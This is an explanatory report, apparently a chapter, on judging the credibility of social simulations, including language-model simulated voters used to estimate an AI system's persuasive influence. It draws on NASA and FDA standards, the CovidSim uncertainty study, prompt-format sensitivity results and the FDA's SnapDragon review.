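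| Level | Uncertainty characterisation | Results robustness |
|---|---|---|
| **4** | Statistical analysis of the uncertainty in all outputs, after rigorous and validated propagation of all known sources | Sensitivity known in numbers for most parameters, including most or all of the most sensitive, and for many combinations |
| **3** | Numerical estimates for most outputs, after propagation of all known sources | Sensitivity known in numbers for many parameters, including many of the most sensitive, and for some combinations |
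| **2** | Most sources identified, put in numbers and correctly classified, with simplified propagation | Sensitivity known in numbers for a few parameters, with few or none of the most sensitive identified |
| **1** | Sources of input uncertainty described in words, with no account of their effect on the output | Sensitivity estimated by analogy with similar problems |
| **0** | Insufficient evidence | Insufficient evidence |

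"Propagation" means working out how uncertainty in the inputs affects the outputs, often by running the model many times with different inputs. As a guide, "few" means under 20% of the parameters, "many" means 20% to 50%, and "most" means over 50%, including all the most sensitive parameters.

The robustness factor grades how well a team knows its model's sensitivities, so a highly sensitive model can still reach level 4. This is right, because a model should be sensitive where the real system is. In Granovetter's example, a small change in one person's threshold turns a riot of 100 people into a riot of one, and a simulation of that crowd should be just as sensitive to the change.

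### Chance and ignorance

To reach level 2 for uncertainty, a team has to separate random variation from lack of knowledge. NASA calls random variation "aleatory" uncertainty, which nobody can reduce without changing the system or how it operates. For example, whether a scandal breaks in the last week of a campaign is largely a matter of chance. NASA calls lack of knowledge "epistemic" uncertainty. Better information can reduce it, for example by helping the team determine whether Ana's responsiveness is 0.2 or 0.3.

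Running the simulation more times does not reduce ignorance. In the earlier example, 216 runs were enough to estimate the model's average change in support to within 0.2 points. If the modeller has set everyone's responsiveness too low, that estimate is precise but wrong, and only data on people can correct it.

More runs also don't remove chance from the state's actual vote, which happens only once. Suppose the average change is 1.1 points, the changes follow a bell curve, and the standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs reflects real luck. The change would then exceed 2 points in about 27% of campaigns. Whoever sets a limit should specify whether it applies to the average campaign or to an unlucky one.

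A team can separate chance from ignorance about the parameters by running one set of parameter values with many random seeds, then repeating this with other sets. Results vary within a set because of chance, while the spread between sets reflects uncertainty about the parameters. *Modeling for COVID-19 college reopening decisions*, a case study of Cornell University, illustrates the use of many sets. In June 2020, nobody had accurately measured some key inputs for student populations. The modellers gave each parameter a plausible range and simulated infections under 2,000 combinations of values, chosen to cover every range evenly. They then estimated how strongly each parameter affected the number of infections.

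When a language model generates Ana's replies, they vary from run to run because of the software's settings. A team can easily measure this variation and mistakenly report it as the uncertainty. But it may have little to do with luck in a real campaign, and it leaves out what the team doesn't know about real voters.

### CovidSim and its 940 parameters

CovidSim, an epidemic model from Imperial College London, simulates individuals who infect one another at home, work, school and university. In March 2020 it helped move the UK government's policy from herd immunity to suppressing the virus. In a study published in 2021, researchers at CWI, a mathematics and computing institute in Amsterdam, and several other institutions tested how uncertainty in the model's inputs affected the number of deaths it predicted.

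The model had 940 input parameters, although many, such as those for vaccination, were not used in the COVID-19 runs. With advice from the model's developers, the researchers varied 60 parameters in exploratory tests and kept the 19 that mattered most. They gave each a plausible range, treated every value in it as equally likely, and ran the model 3,000 times for each of two policy scenarios. Both scenarios combined case isolation and household quarantine with school closures and social distancing, which switched on and off depending on the number of new intensive-care cases per week.

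| | Stricter scenario | Looser scenario |
|---|---|---|
| **People infected by each case at the start (R<sub>0</sub>)** | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| **Weekly intensive-care cases that switch closures and distancing on / off** | 60 / 15 | 400 / 300 |
| **Average relative spread of the inputs** | 0.195 | 0.195 |
| **Average relative spread of predicted deaths** | 0.610 | 0.387 |
| **Amplification** | 3.1 | 2.0 |

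The relative spread (standard deviation divided by mean) of CovidSim's output was two to three times that of its inputs, a ratio called amplification. For the stricter scenario, Imperial's original report had predicted 8,700 deaths, and a newer version of the code gave 9,500. The average over the 3,000 runs was almost twice as high, and a few plausible combinations of inputs gave totals five or six times as high.

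Three parameters accounted for about half of the variation in the stricter scenario and two thirds in the looser one: the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious, the effect of social distancing on contacts, and the delay before case isolation began. The last two concern the response to the epidemic, not the virus. That is a bad sign for social simulation, where almost every parameter describes human behaviour.

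Even these wide ranges did not describe the real death toll well. The simulated epidemic started too slowly in both scenarios. The researchers concluded that varying the parameters was not enough, because the model's structure and the choice of scenario were also uncertain. A simulated electorate could fail in the same way if the program has no national media, because varying Ana's responsiveness, however widely, will not show what national media would do.

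None of this makes Imperial's advice wrong. Its modellers had not claimed that their figures would match later deaths. Their main message was that doing nothing would be disastrous and that the government would have to combine several measures. This did not depend on whether the total was 9,000 or 18,000.

By NASA's percentages, varying 60 of 940 parameters counts as "few", so a literal reading gives this large study level 2 for robustness. A fair reviewer would exclude the unused parameters from the count and give credit for finding the most influential parameters. The reviewer might still withhold level 3 for uncertainty, because the researchers knew that the model's structure was uncertain but could not propagate that uncertainty to the results.

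The findings matter most where there is a hard limit, such as the number of intensive-care beds. A single prediction can fall below that limit even when running the model with its full range of inputs shows a serious chance of exceeding it. In the looser scenario, a single run with the standard inputs reached 50,000 deaths after about 600 days, while other plausible inputs got there in under 200. CWI's *Multiple simulations best for Covid-19 predictions* says this uncertainty is "not a reason to disregard modelling" and asks forecasters to run many simulations with slightly different assumptions.

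### Same meaning, different format

An epidemic model has a list of parameters to vary, but a population simulated with a language model also depends on prompts, and small changes in a prompt can have surprisingly large effects. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, tested this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

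Two language-model agents played ten rounds. Their instructions always had the same meaning, that the agent was strategic and wanted to maximise its payoff, but the researchers wrote them as plain prose, as a bulleted list or as a table. They ran each version 30 times. With OpenAI's gpt-5.2, agents with the bulleted list cooperated 76 percentage points less often than agents with the prose. The gap varied enormously between models:

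| Language model | Approximate gap in cooperation, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| **claude-haiku-4-5** | 77 |
| **gpt-5.2** | 76 |
| **gemini-2.5-flash** | 36 |
| **deepseek-v3.2** | 1 |

With gpt-5.2, switching the prompt from prose to bullet points could nearly reverse a researcher's conclusion that self-interested agents learn to cooperate. Testing only deepseek-v3.2 would not reveal this sensitivity to format. Describing the game in moral terms also raised cooperation. How the program displayed the record of earlier rounds had little effect, usually less than 10 percentage points.

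In a second test, 100 agents with fixed views on AI regulation posted and replied for 15 rounds on a simulated social network. Ye and colleagues measured the share of interaction that took place between agents on the same side:

| What changed | Share of interaction within the same side |
|---|---|
| **Like-minded agents became slightly more likely to be linked** | Rose from 0.46 to 0.54 |
| **Opponents or supporters of regulation held the best-connected positions** | 0.69 with opponents, 0.76 with supporters |
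| **The feed showed 10 posts instead of 5** | Rose from 0.54 to 0.57 |
| **Length of memory, or how often agents were active** | No significant change |

The first change altered the conclusion because it moved the network from mostly cross-party conversation to mostly conversation among allies. Swapping the best-connected agents changed the strength of the echo chamber but not whether there was one.

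Ye and colleagues rightly distinguish these results from the effect of bullet points. Real social networks differ in how often like-minded people are linked, so a result that holds only in some networks still supports a claim about the world, but the researcher should limit the claim to those networks. Ye and colleagues call such a result "scope-limited". Storing a biography as a list does not make a real person less cooperative, so a result that depends on that format is "implementation-sensitive" and may reveal nothing about people.

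Neither test measured persuasion, and the agents in the second could not change their minds. The effect of the format of Ana's profile on a predicted shift in support is therefore unknown, and it may differ for newer models. The team can check for this effect by rewriting every profile in three or four equivalent ways, repeating the simulation with several companies' language models, and seeing whether the result stays on the same side of the limit.

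NASA's robustness levels are hard to apply to these simulations because they are based on percentages of a total, and there are endless ways to word a prompt. Ye and colleagues list 13 aspects of a simulation to vary, from the language model to the order of interactions. A team that tested three of them could claim 23%, or "many", even if it tried only two wordings of each. Ye and colleagues consider two variants of a prompt weak evidence.

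Cost is a reasonable objection to such audits, since every variant multiplies the number of runs. Under the proposal, researchers would test less when they are only exploring ideas and most when a simulation informs policy, and the engineering standards follow the same principle. A few variants could be enough for a simulation used to rank possible experiments, but not for one used to clear an AI system for release.

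Results can also depend on whose reactions the team counts. Dave and colleagues used their simulated AI market to study what happens when evaluators keep the questions in benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) private. Scores moved closer to users' satisfaction on 10 of 13 benchmarks and further away on three. The direction was the same for 12 of the 13 when fixed rules replaced the language models. But when the researchers counted only the consumers who cared most about safety, four of the 13 benchmarks switched category. A verdict on an AI system's influence could depend in the same way on whether the team counts all voters or only undecided ones. The researchers also rated each structural assumption as "calibrated", "anchored" or "stipulated", which takes little effort and lets readers see which numbers somebody simply chose.

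### Meeting a fixed limit

Engineers have to decide whether a model's result meets a limit, even when uncertainty leaves a range of possible results. They often allow for this by making the result worse on purpose before they compare it with the limit. NASA calls this adjustment a model uncertainty factor. Analysts can multiply the result, add to it, or do both. They base the size of the adjustment on past experience more than on data, and the factor is itself uncertain.

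Take an invented example. A simulation predicts that an AI system will shift support for the ballot proposal by 2 percentage points, and the regulator's limit is 3. With an error factor *f*, the system clears the limit if

$$2 \times f < 3$$

and therefore only if *f* is below 1.5. The two factors in the table stand for a simulation with a good record and one with a poor record:

| Error factor | Adjusted shift | Outcome | Simulated shifts that would clear the limit | Simulated shifts that would show a breach |
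|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1.2** | 2.4 | Clears by 0.6 points | Below 2.5 | Above 3.6 |
| **2** | 4.0 | Fails by 1 point | Below 1.5 | Above 6 |

A system that fails with a safety factor of 2 may still be within the limit. If the simulation could be wrong by a factor of 2 in either direction, a simulated shift of 2 points means the true shift could be anywhere from 1 to 4 points. With a limit of 3 points, any simulated shift between 1.5 and 6 points is inconclusive, and the team needs better evidence to determine whether the system is over the limit.

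Much depends on where the factor comes from. A factor of 2 may sound extravagant, but it would barely have covered the difference between CovidSim's original prediction and the average of the 3,000 runs. A developer could base it on a record of past forecasts by dividing the real shift by the predicted one in each case and taking the largest ratio. If the new case is like the old ones, the chance that its ratio will be larger than all *n* in the record is

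$$\frac{1}{n+1}$$

With 19 past comparisons, that is 1 in 20. The condition is demanding, because there is no such assurance from the record about untested situations.

Multiplying by a safety factor also fails when the simulated voters do not react at all to some new kind of argument. The program then predicts a shift of 0, which stays under the limit however large the factor is. Adding an allowance deals with this. In the example, applying a factor of 1.2 and then adding an allowance of 0.5 points gives 2.9, just under the limit.

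Cautious people can also allow for the same doubt twice. Suppose the regulator believes that harm starts at 6 points and sets the limit at 3 in case that belief is wrong. An additional error factor of 2 then covers a separate doubt, about the simulation. But if the regulator halved the limit because it distrusts simulations, the factor repeats that precaution, and the developer has to allow for a fourfold error in the simulation. NASA recommends that analysts record which uncertainties each factor is meant to cover, which would let a reviewer tell these cases apart.

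### Models that err on the side of caution

Another approach builds caution into the model. The EPA has long used "screening-level" models of people's exposure to pollutants. According to *Modelling of Pollutants in Complex Environmental Systems* (2015), these models leave out where people spend their time and generally overestimate exposure, because they assume high-end conditions by default. If such a model still puts exposure below the limit, a more detailed one probably would too. If it puts exposure above the limit, the pollutant may still be harmless, and the sensible next step is a more realistic "higher-tiered" model.

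A developer could screen an AI system with arithmetic. Trials in the earlier example found an effect of 3 points among users, and the developer expected 20% of voters to use the system. For a cautious estimate, assume that 40% use it, that nothing fades before polling day, and that influence on friends doubles the total:

$$0.40 \times 3 \times 2 = 2.4$$

This is below the limit of 3, so the developer might not need a simulation. With 60% of voters, the answer is 3.6, and the developer would have to replace the cautious assumptions with evidence.

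The method works only if the modeller knows which assumptions are cautious. Assuming more of a pollutant in the air raises estimated exposure, but assuming people are easier to persuade can raise or lower an AI system's estimated effect. Suppose Ana, at 0.40, first sees the AI system's message at position 0.60 and then an opponent's message at 0.10. With her usual tolerance of 0.25, she moves to 0.46 and ignores the opponent. Without the AI system she would have stayed at 0.40, so its effect is 0.06. A careful modeller might make her easier to persuade by raising her tolerance to 0.40, but then the opponent's message moves her too. She ends at about 0.35 if she has seen the AI system's message and at 0.31 if she has not, so the "cautious" setting has cut the system's effect to about 0.04. Before calling a simulation conservative, a team needs a sensitivity analysis to find out whether each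 assumption raises or lowers the result.

### What a false alarm and a miss would cost

In the invented example, suppose the simulation is accurate and the true shift is 2 points. A factor of 2 then produces a false alarm, so the developer has to run another trial and delay the release. Now suppose real voters respond twice as strongly as simulated ones, and the developer uses a factor of 1.2. The adjusted shift of 2.4 points is below the limit, but the true shift is 4 points. Among 4 million voters, that is 160,000 votes, while the limit allowed for 120,000.

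How much caution is reasonable depends on how these two costs compare. Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm, *M* the cost of a miss, and *p* the probability that the true shift exceeds the limit. Releasing the system has an expected cost of *pM*, and holding it back costs (1 − *p*)*F*. Holding it back is the cheaper choice when

$$p > \frac{F}{F + M}$$

If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should hold back whenever the probability of being over the limit is above 5%. A factor based on 19 past comparisons meets that standard, since a result that only just passes has a 1 in 20 chance of being over the limit. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the acceptable probability falls to 1%, and the developer needs 99 comparisons. The rule that evidence should grow with the stakes follows here from the arithmetic.

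Deciding how much weight to give the harm from a false alarm relative to the harm from a miss is a political judgement, like setting the scale of consequences. A developer should not make it alone, because the developer bears most of the harm from a false alarm and little of the harm from a miss.

A record of how predictions compared with real effects is harder to obtain. Hewitt and colleagues compared GPT-4's predictions with real effects in 70 survey experiments, which could supply a safety factor for fixed messages shown to individuals. No similar set of comparisons exists for the shift that an AI system causes across a whole population. A factor of 1.2 or 2 would currently be a guess, so a regulator should set it, like any credibility goal, before the developer runs the simulation.

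## Independent review and the decision to accept a model

A regulator who has set the credibility goals and the error factor in advance still has to decide whether the evidence is good enough. NASA's standard requires a project to determine and report a level for each credibility factor but sets no pass mark, so a decision-maker may accept one simulation at level 1 and reject another at level 3. Few decision-makers are modellers, so their decisions depend heavily on who has checked the work and what the analysts report.

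### NASA's review levels

NASA grades reviews of the model and reviews of a particular analysis on nearly the same scale:

| Level | Reviewers | What they must cover |
|---|---|---|
| **4** | Independent peers, who also grade the evidence themselves and reproduce the results | All the other factors in the assessment |
| **3** | Independent peers | All the other factors in the assessment |
| **2** | Peers inside the organisation, in a formal review | At least data pedigree, verification and validation (for the model), or input pedigree, uncertainty and robustness (for the analysis) |
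| **1** | Peers inside the organisation, in an informal review | The same as level 2 |
| **0** | Insufficient evidence | |

A peer is someone of equal technical standing to the people who did the work. A review is formal if the project has sanctioned it and the reviewers follow explicit rules. In an informal review, a colleague might read through the code and approve it.

At level 4, reviewers of the simulation of Ana's state would have to repeat the comparison with real volunteers and get the same match. They can't expect identical numbers, because every run includes random draws. In the earlier example, 216 runs were enough to estimate the average change in support to within 0.2 percentage points. If the reviewers also do 216 runs, then in 95% of cases the two averages should differ by no more than about

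$$0.2 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 0.28 \text{ points}$$

A larger difference would suggest that the developer's instructions were incomplete or that the language model had changed. If the provider has withdrawn it, nobody can reach level 4.

Levels 1 to 4 all require a favourable review, so a model in which an independent panel finds serious faults looks the same on NASA's chart as one that nobody reviewed. Decision-makers therefore need to read the findings as well as the grade. NASA requires projects to report the findings of any review but does not require them to hold one, so a team that expects bad findings can avoid them by not holding a review.

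Reviewers may also accept a model's assumptions without examining them. The Institute of Medicine's *Assessing the Use of Agent-Based Models for Tobacco Regulation* (2015) repeats a warning from the National Research Council's 2007 report on environmental models that panels often begin with "implicit acceptance of all the key assumptions" behind a model's concept and then examine only how the modellers built and applied it. For example, a panel of software engineers could check a simulated electorate's code thoroughly without asking whether people really ignore every message more than 0.25 away from their own opinion on the model's scale.

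### What analysts must tell decision-makers

NASA requires analysts to report more than their best estimate. Along with the uncertainty and the warnings described earlier, they must report:

- the level achieved on each factor and how far it falls short of the threshold;
- the findings of any technical reviews;
- the education, training and experience of the people who built and ran the model;
- any requirements that the project waived;
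- the risks of relying on the results, and the reasons for accepting those risks.

If a project has no records showing that analysts respected the model's assumptions and limits, they must include a warning about that too. This stops a team from making a model look better by keeping poor records.

NASA recommends, but does not require, that analysts state whether the results are credible enough for their intended use and report any dissenting technical opinions. A regulator should require both. Suppose four software engineers approve a simulated electorate, but the panel's only expert on persuasion objects that the voters never get angry. A report that mentioned only a "favourable review" would leave out the most relevant opinion on the panel.

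### Peer review and proprietary models at the EPA

The EPA's 2009 guidance treats peer review as the main source of independent judgement about a model. Reviewers assess whether the assumptions, methods and conclusions are scientifically sound. They also check whether the model suits the regulatory decision, which is especially important when an agency reuses an existing model. They do not comment on the policy. If a regulator were setting a limit on AI influence, reviewers would judge whether a simulation could detect a 2-point shift in support, but not where to set the limit.

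The EPA prefers non-proprietary models but accepts a proprietary one if it offers the most reliable and best-accepted description of a system. In that case, it expects public documentation of the model's theory, how the model was checked for bugs, and the reasons for considering the results good enough for the decision. Outsiders should also get the input and output data, as far as practicable, so that they can replicate the results.

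A developer could document most of a simulated electorate in this way without publishing the language model. Outsiders could use the prompts and replies to recalculate the reported 1.1-point shift, but not to test new conditions such as an opposing campaign. Outside reviewers therefore need to be able to run the simulation as well as read its records. The data may also include private conversations with real users, which the developer should not publish.

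### When the evidence falls short

The FDA recommends asking, after testing, whether the team tested all the model's relevant features and how its predictions compare with the threshold for the decision. Suppose the threshold is a 2-point shift in support. If the simulation predicts a 0.3-point shift, the true shift would have to be more than six times as large to exceed the threshold. If it predicts 1.8 points, the true shift would only have to be a little over 11% larger, so accepting that prediction may require stronger evidence.

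Under VV 40 and the FDA's guidance, a team with too little evidence has several options:

| Option | Example for a simulated electorate | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| **Gather more evidence** | Run a month-long trial with volunteers | The trial takes time and may show that the simulation is wrong |
| **Lower the model's influence** | Base the decision mainly on data from a limited release | The developer needs good data on real users |
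| **Narrow the use** | Use the simulation only to predict the effect of a single conversation | The original question remains unanswered |
| **Change the model** | Add an opposing campaign | Earlier validation may no longer apply |

Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, also consider redesigning the system or adding margin to it, instead of changing the model (Hu, Urbina and Mullins, *A Perspective on the Integration of Verification and Validation*). An AI developer could limit the number of political conversations per user, so that even a pessimistic estimate of the AI's influence stays within the acceptable level.

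They also suggest a way to decide how much to spend on evidence. Let *L<sub>d</sub>* be the cost of developing and testing the model, *p<sub>f</sub>* the probability of failure, and *L<sub>f</sub>* the cost of that failure. The aim is to minimise the total

$$S_T = L_d + p_f L_f$$

Suppose a wrong release would cost society 100 units and has a 10% chance of happening without further trials, so the expected cost is 10 units. A trial that costs 3 units and cuts the probability to 4% lowers the total expected cost to 7. If a second trial costs another 3 units and cuts the probability to 2%, the total rises to 8, so the regulator should stop after the first.

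If the developer would bear only a tenth of the harm, its own total would be 1 without a trial and 3.4 with one, so it would save money by running no trials. In practice, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge, nobody knows exactly how much a given test will reduce the probability of failure.

### The FDA's simulated smokers

The FDA has had to decide whether to accept a social simulation. A 2009 law gave it authority over tobacco products and required it to consider the health of the whole population. In CAsToR's *Simulation Modeling in Tobacco Regulatory Science* (2021), Kenneth Warner, a tobacco researcher at the University of Michigan, contrasts this requirement with the agency's usual task of judging whether a drug is safe and effective for individual patients. The FDA became interested in agent-based models because people influence one another's smoking.

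Sandia began developing one for the agency in May 2010, called SnapDragon (Social Network Analysis for Policy on Directed Graph Networks). Like the rule for Ana, it used bounded confidence. Each simulated person had an opinion of a tobacco product, from 0 to 1, which moved towards a weighted average of the opinions of contacts within their tolerance.

People started using the product when their opinion rose above an "initiation threshold" and stopped when it fell below a lower "cessation threshold". The gap between the thresholds represented addiction. With invented thresholds of 0.7 and 0.4, someone whose opinion was 0.5 would be a smoker if it had once been above 0.7 and had not since fallen below 0.4, and a non-smoker otherwise. The modellers represented an anti-smoking campaign as an extra contact with a fixed low opinion, and a price rise as an increase in both thresholds.

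The FDA asked the Institute of Medicine to assess SnapDragon and advise on the use of agent-based models in tobacco policy. The committee included experts in sociology, economics, epidemiology and tobacco research, according to Medical Xpress' *Report gives guidance to FDA on tobacco policy and public health* (2015). The committee examined the model as it stood on 31 July 2014 and published its report in March 2015.

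The committee's main objections concerned the way the simulated people behaved:

- **Smoking did not change opinions.** Many real teenagers try a cigarette and never become regular smokers, probably in many cases because they dislike it. In SnapDragon, opinions affected behaviour, but behaviour did not affect opinions.
- **Friends did not respond to what people did.** A smoker and a non-smoker who both had an opinion of 0.5 would influence their friends in exactly the same way.
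- **People could start at any age.** Among real smokers aged 30 to 34, 89.8% had started by age 19 and 99.2% by age 26. In SnapDragon, repeated contact with people who liked cigarettes could turn a 40-year-old into a new smoker.
- **Relapse made little sense.** Many people who quit start again because they crave nicotine. A simulated former smoker would first have to develop a high opinion of cigarettes again.

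The Institute of Medicine committee also found little data behind SnapDragon. The model had 250 hypothetical people, and its examples used a randomly generated social network. The developers had chosen parameter values to demonstrate how the model worked, and had used national data only to bring its smoking rates close to the observed level. Because the model had so many adjustable values, this match was weak evidence for it. Nobody had tested whether the model could predict how many people would start smoking, quit or be smokers at a given time.

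The committee decided that fixing these problems would amount to building a new model. It therefore suggested no repairs and recommended that the FDA's tobacco centre not pursue SnapDragon as an aid to regulatory decisions.

In the developers' defence, SnapDragon was still exploratory, and they kept changing it after July 2014. Sandia National Laboratories had itself said that comprehensive validation would require new data combining social networks, opinions and behaviour. Two journals also accepted papers about the model during the committee's study. This does not contradict the committee's decision, because a paper can contribute a useful idea even if its model is a poor basis for regulation. An AI developer should not treat journal publication as sufficient evidence for using a simulation to approve a release.

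### The committee's advice and what followed

The Institute of Medicine committee did not reject agent-based models in general. It thought they could be useful because smoking has such a strong social component, and it gave the FDA this advice:

- Ask subject-matter experts which behaviours are plausible before building the model.
- Use both simple and detailed models, because added detail does not guarantee realism.
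- Collect data on how people make decisions and influence one another.
- Build models with different methods and investigate why their results differ.
- Employ or have access to people who can commission, evaluate and explain models.
- Take the uncertainty of the findings into account when choosing a policy.

The committee warned that sensitivity analysis may show how a model works without showing how its results relate to the real world. It also proposed a framework for evaluating resources, technical practice, suitability for purpose, communication and effects on policy. External experts should join internal reviewers, and the evaluation should begin early. The committee did not want the FDA to use the framework as a mechanical checklist.

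The FDA later used a different kind of model, a compartmental model, to study a limit on nicotine in cigarettes. It divides the population into groups by characteristics such as age, sex and tobacco use, and moves people between groups at specified rates. Sandia wrote the original code, according to the FDA's user guide, and FDA researchers extended it. Rates of starting and quitting tobacco use are inputs to this model, whereas SnapDragon was meant to explain them through social influence.

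In its peer review plan, the FDA provisionally classed *Methodological Approach to Modeling the Potential Impact of a Nicotine Product Standard* as a "highly influential scientific assessment". A contractor, ICF, chose four outside scientists, checked them for conflicts of interest and collected their written comments. ICF's *External Letter Peer Review of FDA's Methodological Approach* (2023) is dated 9 May. That September, the FDA (2023) published its replies beside the reviewers' comments. It named the reviewers but did not say who made each comment.

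The FDA made changes in response to the review. One reviewer pointed out that the validation compared an old version of the model with data that ended in 2012. The FDA added a comparison between a projection published in 2018 and smoking rates from 2015 to 2022, so part of the test covered years after the projection was published. It also added an analysis in which 25% fewer people started smoking.

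Another reviewer noted that rates of starting and quitting were changing quickly, probably because of effects that spread through the population. The reviewer considered the FDA's sensitivity analyses sufficient for this study but said that future models should try to include those effects. The FDA agreed. Eight years after the committee's report, the agency still left out the kind of social process that SnapDragon was meant to represent.

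Two of the four reviewers, Rafael Meza and David Levy, had led CAsToR, a tobacco-modelling centre with funding from the FDA and the National Institutes of Health. This does not show that they were biased, and one of the four anonymous reviewers criticised parts of the method. In a small field, most qualified experts may have a connection to the people whose work they review. The study of AI persuasion probably has the same problem, so reviewers' funding should be public.

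FDA's *Tobacco Product Standard for Nicotine Yield of Cigarettes* (January 2025) proposed a maximum nicotine level. According to the Food and Drug Law Institute, staff cuts that year eliminated the tobacco centre's expert rule-drafting team, which put the rule's completion in doubt. Agent-based research on tobacco continued outside the agency. At CAsToR's 2021 symposium, Douglas Luke, a member of the Institute of Medicine committee, presented Tobacco Town, a model that explored the effects of policies on tobacco shops.

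### Who could review an AI developer's simulation

The FDA had commissioned SnapDragon and could give outside experts the information they needed. The committee questioned the developers at public meetings and made the draft papers and written answers available on request. A regulator concerned about AI influence may have much less control. The developer may own the simulation, the AI system it is meant to test, and the data on how people use that system. The developer may also have set the threshold for action.

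If only the developer's own staff review the simulation, it can reach at most level 2 on NASA's scale. Hiring outside reviewers helps only if the developer can't choose which reviews to publish. Suppose each panel has a 30% chance of approving a flawed simulation, independently of the others. If the developer consults three panels, there is about a 66% chance that at least one will approve it. A regulator could prevent this by choosing the reviewers itself, or by appointing a contractor as the FDA did, and charging the developer.

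To check a prediction about a state's voters, reviewers would also need access to the simulation code, the language model that simulates the voters, the prompts, and data on how often real people talk to the AI system. They should be able to run new tests as well as inspect old results. Reviewers could work inside the AI company, where they could analyse private conversations without taking copies away. But they would then depend on the company for access and might hesitate to publish criticism for fear of losing it.

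Their agreement with the company should therefore specify what they may see and publish. The company can reasonably remove users' personal details or information that would help someone steal its model, but it should not be able to remove the finding that the simulation failed a credibility goal, or a reviewer's conclusion that it is unfit for its purpose. Delays matter too, because if the AI system comes out eight weeks before the vote on the ballot proposal, a company that can hold back a report for 60 days can keep it from voters until the vote is over.

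Reviewers also need expertise that matches the problem. People who test AI systems for dangerous abilities may know little about how opinions spread through a town. The FDA's experience with SnapDragon suggests that a panel should include social scientists who can recognise implausible behaviour, because people who knew how smokers behave could see its worst problems.

### Does a good process make a model accurate?

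Some engineers object that credibility standards reward teams for following a process without showing that their predictions are accurate. One of them is Barna Szabó of Engineering Software Research and Development, a simulation software company. He says credibility depends on carrying out the right activities, while reliability depends on the size of the error in a particular prediction. In one of his examples, a decision-maker wants to know a spacecraft's margins of safety to within 3%. A chart of NASA credibility levels does not show how large the error is, and Szabó thinks it can create an "illusion of trustworthiness".

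His company has a commercial interest in the argument, since he also urges organisations to demand proof of reliability from software suppliers and criticises older simulation programs. The objection is still reasonable, because a simulation can receive high levels for management and review while its predictions are poor, and a developer could present those levels to the public as if they measured accuracy.

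But Szabó overstates the separation between process and accuracy. NASA's upper levels for validation and uncertainty depend on measurements and numerical estimates, and VV 40 includes a comparison of outputs. The standards leave the acceptable error to the people making the decision. This is reasonable because an error of half a point may matter in a close referendum and be trivial when researchers are choosing experiments.

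SnapDragon also shows why a measure of accuracy is not enough. Its developers could adjust it to match the national smoking rate, so a small error on that output would have been weak evidence of how the model would respond to a new policy. The committee found more serious faults by examining the model's assumptions about people.

Szabó's own test would be hard for a social simulation to pass. He considers predictions reliable only within a model's "domain of calibration", the limits set by its assumptions and the data behind its parameters. A new AI system that persuades people in an unfamiliar way could fall outside that domain. The best answer to his objection is to report both NASA's levels and the errors in past predictions of the quantity the decision depends on.

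It is harder to show that the standards lead to better decisions. Hu and colleagues "posit" that including verification, validation and uncertainty in the process will produce better-informed decisions, but they do not test this. The SnapDragon case is evidence that independent review can stop a regulator from relying on a weak model, but the committee used its own framework, so the case does not show that NASA's or ASME's method would have done the same.

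To test the standards, researchers could collect 30 persuasion simulations, hold back the results of one real trial for each, and ask panels to decide which simulations are accurate enough for a stated use. Half of the panels would receive a NASA-style assessment of each simulation, and the other half would receive an ordinary research paper. If the standards help, the panels given the assessments should accept more of the accurate simulations and reject more of the inaccurate ones.

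## A worked assessment of one simulation in three uses

The simulation, results and limit in this example are invented. A developer simulates 10,000 adults, including Ana, using a language model with fixed open weights that it runs on its own computers. Each adult's profile comes from a real survey respondent. For a simulated year, the adults talk to a chatbot and to one another on a social network.

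The quantity of interest is the mean shift in opinion on a policy, in percentage points. The developer scores agreement with the policy from 0 to 100 and subtracts the average after a year without the chatbot from the average after a year with it. The simulation gives a shift of 1.4 points, and the regulator's limit is 2.

Published simulations can be far smaller than the invented one. *LLM-Agent-based Social Simulation for Attitude Diffusion* (2026) models how an event such as a protest affects attitudes to immigration, using 100 agents, 15 simulated days and one random seed. That comes to 1,500 agent-days, compared with 3.65 million.

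### The three grades

The developer considers the three uses described earlier: choosing experiments (A), estimating a population's response with the help of trials (B), and deciding from the simulation alone (C). NASA's matrix grades them as follows:

| Use | Influence | Consequence of a wrong decision | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 5 (controlling) | I (negligible) or II (minor) | Green at I, yellow at II |
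| **B** | 3 (moderate) | IV (significant) or V (catastrophic) | Yellow at IV, red at V |
| **C** | 5 (controlling) | IV (significant) or V (catastrophic) | Red at both |

In use A, nobody has tested the forty candidate tactics on people. The researchers' judgement also informs the choice, but NASA's influence table covers only data and other models, so the simulation's influence is 5. A bad ranking wastes some money and volunteer time, which makes the consequence negligible or minor. At influence 5, the next consequence column, moderate, is red, so use A stays out of the red only while nobody cites a tactic's low rank as evidence that the tactic is harmless.

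Use B gets influence 3 because the developer has limited data on the real system, from a small release, and ample data on similar systems. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) provides data of the second kind, from persuasive conversations that lasted nine minutes on average. Such data can fairly be called ample for one conversation, but the word is generous for a year of conversations, so a strict reviewer could put the influence higher.

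With the same simulation, chatbot and trials, use B can then be graded yellow or red, depending on a judgement about how much harm the policy could do before it is reversed. If the policy is a tax rise, a later parliament can repeal it, so a wrongly influenced vote is a significant consequence and the grade is yellow. If the policy would end childhood vaccination, children could die before anyone reversed it, so the consequence is catastrophic and the grade is red.

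The developer has a reason to argue that the assessment should be based on the tax rise. But people can ask a general-purpose chatbot about any policy, so the regulator should consider the most serious policy that the chatbot is likely to influence. This moves use B towards red unless the developer can restrict the topics. The choice of policy doesn't affect use C, which is red in both cases.

### Goals and shortfalls

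The author set the goals below because neither NASA nor ASME specifies which level a grade requires. The goals are based on an assumed yellow grade for both A and B. If B is red, C's goals apply to it. A goal of 0 means the use needs no evidence on that factor.

| Factor | Level reached | Use A: goal (shortfall) | Use B: goal (shortfall) | Use C: goal (shortfall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Data pedigree** | 0 | 0 (none) | 1 (1) | 3 (3) |
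| **Verification** | 2 | 1 (none) | 2 (none) | 3 (1) |
| **Validation** | 1 | 1 (none) | 2 (1) | 3 (2) |
| **Input pedigree** | 2 | 1 (none) | 2 (none) | 3 (1) |
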